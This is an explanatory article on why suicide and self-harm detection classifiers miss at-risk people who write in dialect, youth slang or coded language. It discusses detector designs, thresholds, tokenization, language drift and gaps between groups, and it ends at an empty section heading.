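# How dialect, slang and coded language cause crisis-detection classifiers to miss people at risk

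## What crisis-detection classifiers do and what a missed case means

A crisis-detection classifier scores a message or conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers an action when the score passes a set level. Social platforms, text helplines and AI chatbots use these classifiers because people write far more messages than staff could read. Developers build them from examples of how people have expressed distress in the past, so someone who writes in a regional dialect, the slang of their age group or a code known only to their friends may get a low score while being in as much danger as anyone else.

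Researchers have rarely measured this loss directly by counting how many at-risk messages a classifier catches in each dialect or year. Much of the evidence comes indirectly from related tasks, such as tests of idioms or toxic-language classifiers.

### From message to action

Suppose a user types "I feel like a burden to everyone lately" to a chatbot. The message doesn't mention death or self-harm, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists a sense of being a burden among the implicit signs of suicide risk. The classifier scores the message, sometimes using earlier turns of the conversation as well, and gives it, say, 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags messages that score above a threshold the developer chose in advance. It would flag this one if the threshold were 0.5, but if it were 0.8, nobody at the company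 would learn about the message.

Products respond differently to a flag. Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows a crisis banner, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, while Google's Gemini stops the conversation and shows crisis resources. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes another option, moving a sensitive conversation to a safer model.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a longer process, which includes human review, for users who have nominated a trusted adult. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation before any alert goes out. The reviewers see only what the automated stage passes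 to them, and even that may be more than they can handle. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

A person whose message the classifier misses may still get help, since the chatbot may respond well on its own. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. To do this, the chatbot has to understand the same unfamiliar words that the classifier missed. Its referrals can also be wrong. *Is ChatGPT Helpful When You’re Having Suicidal Thoughts?*, a page from Quebec's online suicide prevention service, suicide.ca, warns of wrong phone numbers and services that do not exist.

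### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of crisis-detection classifier is the word list. Lv, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Creating a Chinese suicide dictionary for identifying suicide risk on social media*, built one for Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site. They collected 1,653 posts by 31 users whose names they checked against news reports of suicides, and added 3,000 posts by 1,000 ordinary users. Eight researchers searched these posts and two general sentiment dictionaries for words that suggested risk. Three others cut the 7,908 candidates to 1,862 and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A program then searched a large body of Weibo posts for words of similar meaning and added 306, bringing the total to 2,168 words in 13 categories.

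The program finds the listed words in a post, adds up their weights and marks the post as at risk if the total reaches three. One heavy word is enough, as is a light word together with a medium one. A word outside the list adds nothing, whatever it means to the writer. The scores for suicidal expression had a moderate correlation of 0.507 with expert ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This correlation does not measure how many at-risk posts the list missed.

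Lv and colleagues removed words from their list that were rare on Weibo or whose meaning changed with context. Both rules cut false alarms, but they can also exclude dialect and slang, because regional words are often rare in a national sample and slang often consists of common words with a second meaning. Lv and colleagues recognized that vocabulary changes and wrote that such a dictionary needs constant expansion.

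Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, combined a phrase list with machine learning. They gathered tweets using 62 phrases drawn from suicide forums and blogs. A model trained on 816 hand-labelled tweets then sorted the gathered tweets into seven classes, including possible suicidal intent, memorials, news reports and flippant remarks. Of the 78 tweets that annotators had labelled as possible suicidal intent, the model found 58 and put 15 of the other 20 in the flippant class. These results measure crisis recall directly, but mostly for tweets that contained one of the 62 phrases. A tweet that expressed the same despair in other words never reached the model, so it was not counted as a miss.

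The same team ran their classifier on a year of tweets and had people label a new sample. The classifier found 111 of the 170 tweets that showed possible suicidal intent, or 65%. In the original test it had found 58 of 78, or 74%, so the share it caught fell by about nine points. Burnap and colleagues describe the new result as within 1% of the original, but the figure it matches is the original precision of 64%. Changing language is one possible cause of the drop. It can't be attributed to language alone, because the samples were small and the year included the death of the actor Robin Williams, which changed what people were tweeting about.

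An encoder classifier uses a small language model instead of a keyword list. The model turns text into numbers, and a final stage learns from labelled examples which patterns of numbers go with risk. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) describes one built with data from users aged 14 to 25 of krisenchat, a German text helpline for young people. Three trained raters labelled 1,348 encounters as not suicidal, as suicidal ideation or as "advanced suicidal engagement", which means that the person had moved towards a plan or an attempt. The team trained the model on 1,011 encounters and tested it on 337. A multilingual encoder turns each message into 768 numbers, a second network takes account of the order of the messages, and the last stage gives a probability for each label.

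The encoder model reached an average AUC of 0.89. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An older design that the team trained for comparison, which represents each word with fixed numbers, reached 0.77. Despite its high AUC, the encoder model had modest recall, correctly labelling 65% of the encounters with ideation and 72% of those with advanced engagement. Most of its errors confused one level of risk with another, and Thomas and colleagues report that it labelled only about 1% of suicidal sessions as not suicidal. This is a strong result on language close to the training data, but they did not break it down by dialect. They also caution that the encoder will not fully capture irregular or misspelled language, and that keeping up with new youth usage depends on collecting fresh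 data.

The newest kind of classifier uses a large language model as a judge, which reads the conversation and gives a verdict according to written instructions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, uses one. A fast filter tuned for high recall first picks out any message that might matter, and the slower judge then checks each of those messages. If the judge confirms suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. If the filter misses a message because of its unusual wording, the judge never checks it, even if the judge would have interpreted the dialect correctly.

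The same researchers looked for misses by running a separate language-model judge four times over 20,000 real conversations. Clinical psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged and Ash's classifier had not. In three of them, a user mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and received no crisis resources. The psychologists found no such failure involving suicide risk. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, but a larger problem is that the psychologists read only sessions a language model had flagged, so the count leaves out any wording that both systems missed. Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound.

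### Recall, precision and the threshold

Recall is the share of messages from people at risk that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that come from people at risk. A false negative, or missed case, is a message from a person at risk that the classifier does not flag. The invented figures below cover one million messages, 500 of them from people at risk, and show the same classifier at a high and a low threshold.

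| | Flagged at 0.8 | Not flagged at 0.8 | Flagged at 0.5 | Not flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk (500) | 300 | 200 | 450 | 50 |
| Not at risk (999,500) | 700 | 998,800 | 8,550 | 990,950 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier finds 300 of the 500 people at risk, so recall is 60%. Of its 1,000 flags, 300 are correct, a precision of 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 finds 150 more people and raises recall to 90%, but it also increases the number of flags to 9,000 and reduces precision to 5%. This adds about 52 false alarms for each additional person found.

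Precision falls this far because at-risk messages are so rare. At 0.5 the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless messages, but 1% of a million is 10,000, far more than the 500 at-risk messages. On a helpline where one message in five comes from someone at risk, the same classifier's precision at that threshold would be about 96%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Precision measured on a balanced test set, such as the German one, in which the researchers evened out the three categories, therefore does not carry over to a social platform.

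The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. A helpline card only briefly irritates a user who is not at risk, so a developer can show many of them. False alarms are more serious when a flag sends a message to someone's parents or takes up an hour of a reviewer's time. Even for alerts to parents, OpenAI leans towards recall. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company accepts occasional false alarms.

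A single recall figure can hide much lower recall for some groups. Suppose that 100 of the 500 at-risk messages are in a dialect that was rare in the training data, and that at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier catches 20 of these and 280 of the other 400. Overall recall is still 60%, but recall for speakers of the dialect is only 20%. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed messages, but it would also produce thousands of false alarms, mostly for people whose writing resembles the training data.

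### Dialect, youth slang and coded language

Dialect, slang and coded language differ in who uses them, how fast they change and why. A remedy for one may therefore do little for another, though people often speak of all three as one problem of "informal language".

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own words, grammar and expressions. In Scots, for example, to greet is to weep, so a person who has "been greeting all night" has been crying, but a model trained on American posts may read the phrase as welcoming people. Dialect speakers aren't trying to hide their meaning, and dialects change slowly, so a developer who collects and labels enough messages can expect them to stay useful for years. When classifiers miss dialect speakers at risk, the cause is therefore mainly whose messages went into the training data.

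Much youth slang gives old words new meanings, as when "I'm dead" means that something was very funny. A classifier that treats the phrase as a warning produces false alarms, but one that has learned to ignore it may miss a person who means it. Slang also changes, so labelled examples become outdated, and a classifier that worked well on one year's teenagers may do worse on the next year's even if nobody has changed it.

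Coded language is wording that a group understands to mean something other than its surface meaning. When people use it to avoid automated moderation, it is called algospeak. The best-known example is "unalive", used in place of words for suicide. Unlike a dialect, algospeak changes in response to detection, because users have a reason to replace a term once a platform starts to act on it.

Dialect, slang and coded language overlap, and a code can spread until teenagers use it as ordinary slang. All three affect a classifier's scores in much the same way, because a model trained on few relevant examples of an expression is less likely to score it high. The missed cases don't stand out in a company's own records, where they look like all the other messages that nobody flagged.

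### What is at stake in 2026

The largest published figures are for ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If the 0.15% rate still holds, about 1.5 million of them have such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can shift the numbers. The estimates probably also leave out people whose wording OpenAI's tools do not recognise.

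Some people at risk tell only a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

Recent tests suggest that detection can fail even when the language is plain. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that the tests misrepresent the system because a new link between accounts can take hours to become active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The testers answered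 that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The dispute is hard to settle from outside. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that the public does not know how often the system fails to send an alert it should have sent.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of how 77 chatbot model variants replied in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in open crisis but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The test is indirect evidence because it measured chatbots' replies and not classifier recall, but people who use dialect or coded language are more likely to be among the unclear cases.

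Lawmakers and courts have begun to take an interest. California's SB 243, which Saltz and Leibowicz cite as an example of emerging regulation, requires operators of companion chatbots, as enacted in October 2025, to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which an operator can do only if its system recognises the expression. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding.

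Anyone in crisis in the United States or Canada can call or text 988. People in Quebec can also call 1 866 277-3553, text 53 53 53 or chat with a counsellor at suicide.ca. All of these services are open 24 hours a day.

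## How unfamiliar wording lowers a classifier's score

Unlike a word list, an encoder classifier can infer something about a word it has never seen from the words around it. But an unfamiliar expression's meaning can still be lost at several stages, from the software that splits the message into pieces to the threshold the developer sets for the final score.

### A worked example

Many classifiers end with a logistic function, which converts a total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

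score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and higher totals bring the score closer to 1. In this invented example, every message starts with a bias of −2 because most messages are harmless. Context, such as a remark about not sleeping for days, adds 1, and an explicit word for suicide adds 3. The total is 2 and the score is 0.88, above the flagging threshold of 0.5. If the writer instead conveys the same meaning with a regional expression that the classifier has no learned weight for, that expression adds 0. The total drops to −1 and the score to 0.27, so the system does not flag the message.

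| Wording (illustrative) | Bias | Context | Key expression | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit word | −2 | +1 | +3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Unknown expression | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Expression learned as harmless | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Unknown expression, stronger context | −2 | +3 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

A classifier that has mostly seen a slang or coded expression in harmless messages may give it a negative weight, which is worse than not knowing it. Stronger context can make up for an unknown word, so a short message is more likely to be missed than a long one that describes the same distress in several ways. In real encoders, a word's effect depends on the words around it, but the last step often still computes the score as a weighted sum of features.

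### From letters to numbers

Before a language model can process a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces. The most common method starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the combinations that occur most often in a sample of text, until it reaches a set vocabulary size. For a model of one language, this is typically 30,000 to 64,000 pieces. The tokenizer then keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which may stay whole while "doin" is split into "do" and "in". In the paper's tests, the British word "jumper" stayed whole only with a vocabulary of at least 64,000 pieces. A tokenizer built from Twitter posts kept "lmao" whole, while those built from Wikipedia and from medical abstracts cut it into three pieces.

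A model can learn what a sequence of fragments means if it sees the sequence often enough, but it may not learn this for a rare word. To measure the effect, Wegmann and colleagues trained small BERT models and tested them on four general language tasks. The model with the best average scored 81.7 out of 100 on the original text, 79.7 on simulated dialect and 68.4 on text with misspellings. This evidence is indirect because none of the tasks involved crisis messages. The two-point drop for dialect probably understates the problem for regional vocabulary, because the simulation changed grammar, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", and left most content words unchanged. Splitting all text into smaller fragments does not easily solve the problem, because a vocabulary of only 500 fragments gave the best result on misspellings, 71.6, but the worst of the five vocabulary sizes on standard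 text.

The model next gives each piece a list of numbers learned from the texts where that piece appeared. For a rare word, those numbers carry little information, and for a word like the Scots "greet", they mostly reflect the standard meaning. Each layer of the model then adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding words, which can correct an initial error if the context is clear and the model has seen similar uses before.

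Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, looked for the layers at which information about self-harm becomes easy to read. They ran posts through four small open language models and recorded the numbers each layer produced for the last piece of the post. For every layer they trained a probe, a simple logistic classifier much like the one in the example above, to separate self-harm posts from others. They did this for two datasets. X-Sensitive supplied 200 self-harm posts and 200 posts with no sensitive content, and SH-Detection supplied 600 posts, half of them about self-harm. In all four models the probes worked best in the last 3% to 7% of the layers.

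| Model | Layers | Best AUC, X-Sensitive | Best AUC, SH-Detection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.703 | 0.923 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28 | 0.804 | 0.972 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0.817 | 0.969 | 0.152 |

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros put the gap at 0.12 to 0.17 in their text, but their scores for the individual models give 0.14 to 0.22. They attribute the gap to figurative language in X-Sensitive and cleaner labels in SH-Detection. The self-harm posts that the probes missed in X-Sensitive mostly used metaphors, referred to pop culture or discussed legal cases and news. The false alarms were mainly awareness campaigns, posts that opened with a content warning and descriptions of someone else's crisis, all of which use crisis vocabulary without expressing the writer's own distress.

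The researchers trained and tested each probe on posts from the same dataset, so they did not test how well a probe transfers to another. Their results still suggest that a high score on one dataset is a poor predictor of the score on another. The probes did much worse on X-Sensitive than on SH-Detection, even when trained on X-Sensitive posts, and a probe trained only on SH-Detection would probably do worse still on X-Sensitive. Part of the gap may be unrelated to wording, since a post about a court case can be labeled "self-harm" even if its writer is not at risk.

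Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also calculated the direction from the average ordinary post to the average self-harm post at each layer. In each model, the directions in the first third of the layers were nearly unrelated to those in the last third, so a detector built on an early layer would not work on a late one.

### Explicit words in the training data

The way researchers collect labelled examples favours explicit wording. In one dataset in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Depression and Suicidal Tendencies in Social Media Data*, all 1,298 tweets mention "suicide", so the dataset leaves out people who express their despair in other words, as do the tweets that Burnap and colleagues gathered by phrase. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* describes a much larger, widely used collection of 232,074 Reddit posts, labelled by the forum in which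 they appeared and by explicit suicidal language.

Choosing training posts by forum has a similar effect to choosing them by keyword. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), two psychologists read the posting histories of 150 people who had written in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The first post there contained an explicit disclosure in 84% of cases. Before that post, 87% of the people had written nothing explicitly suicidal on Reddit, and the rest had expressed only vague or indirect distress. The forum's guidelines encourage people to describe their own experience, while moderators of other mental-health forums filter out explicit suicidal posts. A classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch therefore learns how people write once they have decided to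 disclose, and its training data includes little of what they wrote a few days earlier.

In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) measured how much recall a classifier of this kind loses on indirect wording. They trained BERT on posts from r/SuicideWatch and, as harmless examples, posts from r/teenagers. Recall was 96.7% on Reddit posts held back from training and 88.5% on 1,605 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts only indirectly, so the share of suicidal posts it missed rose from 3.3% to 11.5%.

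A language model wrote the indirect posts, so they are an imperfect substitute for real people's posts and are probably closer to standard English than to dialect or slang. They averaged 420 tokens, but BERT processed at most 256, so some misses may be due to text that was cut off. Because every post in this set was positive, the test could not measure how many false alarms the classifier would raise on harmless posts in similar language.

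The choice of r/teenagers may create another problem, which Song and colleagues did not test. If nearly all the teenage slang in the training data comes from harmless posts, a classifier can learn to treat the slang itself as a sign of safety, as with the expression weighted −1 in the worked example. This is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on words or platform habits that happen to occur with a label. *Depression subtype classification from social media posts* identifies shortcut learning as a possible weakness of its own depression models.

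Reliance on a few telling features may also make a classifier lose accuracy faster over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many types of model on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, then tested them on material from later years. The models that relied on narrow, highly telling features scored best on data from the training period but declined fastest. Models that kept a pre-trained encoder unchanged and trained only a small final stage started lower but declined more slowly. This evidence is indirect, but an explicit word for suicide is a good example of a narrow, highly telling feature.

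### Labels and thresholds

Annotators can also introduce errors. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* (Lao, Lane and Suominen, 2022) describes an older Reddit dataset in which mental health experts rated 245 users and crowdsourced workers rated another 621, on a scale from no risk to severe risk. Agreement was 0.812 among the experts and 0.554 among the crowdsourced workers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The crowdsourced workers tended to rate lower-risk users too high, which would produce false alarms more than misses.

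Lao and colleagues did not examine slang or dialect, where the error may well be in the opposite direction. The "no risk" label in that dataset meant "I don't see evidence that this person is at risk for suicide", and an annotator who did not recognise an expression could choose it in good faith. The classifier would then learn from the training data that the expression is safe. When it missed a case mislabelled the same way in the test data, the miss would be scored as correct, making the reported recall too high.

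The threshold is the last point at which a classifier can miss a message. Developers usually choose it by looking at scores on a validation set, so if that set contains mostly standard wording, the threshold suits standard wording. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, which describes a suicidal-ideation detector, cautions that the detector's settings and measured confidence may not carry over to other cultural and linguistic contexts.

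In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four encoder classifiers on a public collection of mental-health posts and ran them on Reddit comments and tweets. On the original collection, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was about 6 percentage points. It rose to between 20 and 23 points on Reddit and between 50 and 54 on Twitter, mostly because the models' confidence scores stayed very high while they made many more mistakes. In Song and colleagues' two-stage system, the second stage can't correct a confident mistake by BERT on a short post, because it never receives the post.

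Pall and Yadav corrected the confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the totals by a constant before converting them into scores. This cut the average gap by 88% but left the AUC almost unchanged, because it does not change how messages rank. If the constant is 4, the unknown expression in the worked example rises from 0.27 to 0.44, still below 0.5, while the explicit word falls from 0.88 to 0.62. The developer could then lower the threshold to 0.4, but this would flag the same messages, including the same false alarms, as a threshold of about 0.17 before the correction.

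### How the mix of messages changes overall recall

A classifier's overall recall, R, is a weighted average of its recall on each kind of wording:

R = sum over all groups g of (share of group g among at-risk messages) × (recall on group g)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of at-risk messages in familiar wording and 50% of those in unfamiliar wording. If unfamiliar wording makes up 5% of at-risk messages, the classifier catches 88% of all at-risk messages (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50). If unfamiliar wording grows to 30% of at-risk messages, it catches 78% (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50). For every 1,000 people at risk who write one message each, the classifier now misses 220 instead of 120, even though it detects each kind of wording as well as before.

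If recall on unfamiliar wording fell from 50% to zero while the share was still 5%, R would drop only from 88% to 85.5%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

Precision depends on how common at-risk messages are. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, do too. In the earlier example of a million messages, with the threshold at 0.5, doubling the number of people at risk would raise precision from 5% to about 9.5% and leave recall at 90%. The higher precision would make the system seem better, even though it would miss 100 people instead of 50.

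### New words and new meanings

Language change can lower recall in two ways. The first is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X) in Holzinger and Colletti's notation. It happens when people start to use a new word for an old idea, but what the classifier learned about older words is still true. The second is concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the input. It happens when an existing word takes on a new meaning, so the same message may need a different label than it did before and old training labels may be wrong.

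The spread of "unalive" mainly changes the classifier's input. Older posts with explicit words for suicide are still labeled correctly, but the classifier lacks examples of the new term. If a group of teenagers starts using the name of an everyday object as code for self-harm, the older labels also become a problem. Thousands of posts about the object carry a "safe" label that was correct when annotators assigned it. Training on those labels now leads the classifier to misread this group's posts, and a few new examples may not outweigh them.

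New terms are easier to detect than new meanings of familiar words, because only new terms raise the count of words that were absent from the training data. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, a 2022 case study of mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic, examined how such changes in meaning affect efforts to follow a population over time.

In practice the distinction is less sharp, because classifiers process whole messages and the rest of a message may show which meaning the writer intends. A new meaning is most likely to mislead a classifier in short messages that would have looked the same before the meaning changed.

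### Running a classifier on another dataset

Training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another shows the combined effect of all these losses. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found substantial losses when they moved depression classifiers between social platforms.

In Pall and Yadav's recent tests, classifiers had an AUC of about 0.98 on held-back posts from the original collection. The AUC fell to about 0.60 on Twitter and to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit, excluding one model that had already been exposed to the Reddit data. Recall for posts labelled as depression was up to 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on the original collection. They also listed the ten words that most influenced each model's decision about each category. The lists for the original collection and Twitter had no words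 in common in 14 of 16 comparisons. The method for ranking words is unstable, but the result is consistent with the classifiers having learned the vocabulary of one source.

These results are indirect and probably overstate the effect of wording. The Reddit and Twitter datasets have emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into mental-health categories, counting disappointment as depression and annoyance as stress. A classifier may well be right not to label a disappointed comment as depressed. They regrouped the categories in several ways and found similar losses each time, but every version still relied on the emotion labels. The posts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the original collection, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter.

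Other tests found little or no loss. *Sentiment trajectory modeling in mental health discussions via transformer-based analysis* reports that two models trained on Reddit posts did about as well on a second Reddit dataset without further training. Both datasets came from the same platform, so their language may not have differed much. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a stress classifier that was developed from Reddit posts by people with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and reached an F1 score of 82% on Twitter. This is weaker evidence of transfer if the model was also trained on labelled tweets before the test, as models of this type often are.

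The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* found that reported recall for suicide risk ranged from 52% to 99%. The studies differ too much in their samples and methods for anyone to attribute this range to language. One model tested on two outside groups had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.87, well below the near-perfect results some studies report on their own data.

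A small amount of labelled data from the target platform can recover much of the loss. When Pall and Yadav trained their classifiers further on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 labelled tweets, the AUC rose by an average of 0.216. They ran this experiment only once per model and platform, and some of the gain may come from learning the emotion-based labels rather than the new vocabulary. A few hundred labelled examples are also much harder to find for people at risk who write in a particular dialect than for Reddit or Twitter as a whole.

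## Dialects and differences between social groups

A classifier can miss risk because of a dialect's vocabulary, its grammar or the way its speakers disclose distress. A glossary helps with vocabulary but does little about grammar or disclosure.

### Words, grammar and disclosure

Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin may say "my head dey heavy" or "i no get ginger for body" when they feel exhausted or low. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) lists both as expressions that a general-purpose model may misread. A glossary can record that "ginger" means energy in the second phrase. It works best with whole phrases, because a list that flagged every use of "ginger" would mostly pick up text about cooking.

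Grammar can change the meaning of familiar words. In African American English, "I be crying" means that the speaker cries regularly, and "I been tired", with stress on "been", means that the tiredness has lasted a long time. A model that classifies either sentence as a passing mood misses the sign of persistent distress. Looking up each word doesn't help, because the difference is in the grammar.

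Some detectors use grammar rules. In *Developing and validating a parser-based suicidality detection model*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined 1,267 sessions from a Hong Kong text counselling service that contained words related to suicide, and found that 585 were false alarms. Tense accounted for 30% of these, the subject of the sentence for 19% and negation for 14%. Grammar rules removed 105 of the 297 false alarms in the test half and lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.96. Recall started at 1.00 because the team had selected the sessions by keyword, as Burnap and colleagues did with tweets. Such rules also have to fit the way each dialect marks tense and negation.

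Differences in how people disclose distress are the hardest to deal with, because the message may contain no unusual wording. According to *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors*, a study of Chinese depression posts, stigma leads many patients in China to seek care only once they have physical symptoms. Celine Song (2025), in a research plan for Hong Kong forums, expects models trained on English to misread distress that Cantonese speakers voice as indirect complaint, self-deprecation or metaphor. Other people speak of shame before their parents, or write that they pray for rest. A glossary entry for "headache" or "pray" would flag many harmless messages, so a classifier needs the rest of the conversation to tell which messages suggest risk.

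### Depression and suicide risk across groups

Researchers have compared depression detection between racial groups more often than crisis detection between dialects. The depression results are only indirect evidence of how often crisis classifiers miss people at risk, and race is a rough proxy for dialect, since many Black Americans do not write in African American English.

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, with similar ages and gender balance in both groups. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The team trained some models on White users' posts and others on a similar amount of text from Black users, then measured how closely their predictions followed the questionnaire scores.

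| Model | Trained on | Correlation, White users | Correlation, Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and topic features | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Word and topic features | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT features | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT features | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

At best, predictions of depression scores accounted for about 15% of the variation among White users and less than 2% among Black users. Training on Black users' posts did not improve the predictions for Black users, as it should have if the only problem were a lack of training examples.

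Some familiar markers of depression were also linked to it in only one group. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with depression severity, so a model that counts them would tend to raise all Black users' scores without picking out those who need help. The link between depression and five of 23 negative-emotion topics also differed by race. These included worthlessness and despair, which matter for crisis detection too. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in markers the study did not examine, such as tone of voice.

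In the published reply *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the setting may explain the result. Facebook posts are public and give little context, and people who face prejudice may express distress only in private. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more everyday writing. De Freitas adds that Black Americans vary widely in education, income and cultural identity. If the public setting is the main cause, the gap should be smaller in private chatbot conversations.

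Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested models on text from a more private setting, transcripts of clinical interviews. They trained an encoder pretrained on mental-health text and tried two ways to make it fairer. The first, worst-group loss, trains the model on the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. The second adds a penalty for the largest difference in error between groups.

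| Group | Participants with depression | Recall, original | Recall, worst-group loss | Recall, fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 | 46% | 74% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| White | 21 | 71% | 63% | 98% |

With the fairness penalty, the model achieved almost equal recall across groups by flagging nearly everyone. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of people without depression whom the model leaves unflagged, was only 56% to 58% in each group, which implies that the model flagged about 85% of people without depression. The worst-group loss gave a more useful result, but only 24% of the flags for Hispanic participants were correct. All the Hispanic figures are fragile because only three participants in that group had depression.

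Junias and colleagues also gave the interviews to GPT-4o-mini, a large language model, with one labelled interview as an example. Its balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants. The higher accuracy for African American participants fits De Freitas's argument about setting and newer models, though it is based on nine people with depression. Recall for African American and White participants still differed by about 26 points. Adding examples or telling the model to treat groups equally did not reliably close the gap.

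Evidence on suicide risk itself comes mostly from models that predict attempts among patients. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports lower recall for Black and Hispanic patients than for others, and in some tests zero recall for Black patients. But one of the test groups included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, and another included only twelve. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) ran two published models on data from 16,835 adults. One had an AUC of 0.81 and the other 0.68, barely above the 0.66 of existing screening, so one model performing well in a new population does not mean another model will.

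The gap may be smaller when everyone answers the same questions, which leave less room for differences in how people describe distress. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a model based on a fixed questionnaire for teenagers predicted suicide attempts with an AUC of 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for White adolescents, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is only loosely comparable with the one from Facebook posts because the two studies predicted different things.

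### Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin and Spanish

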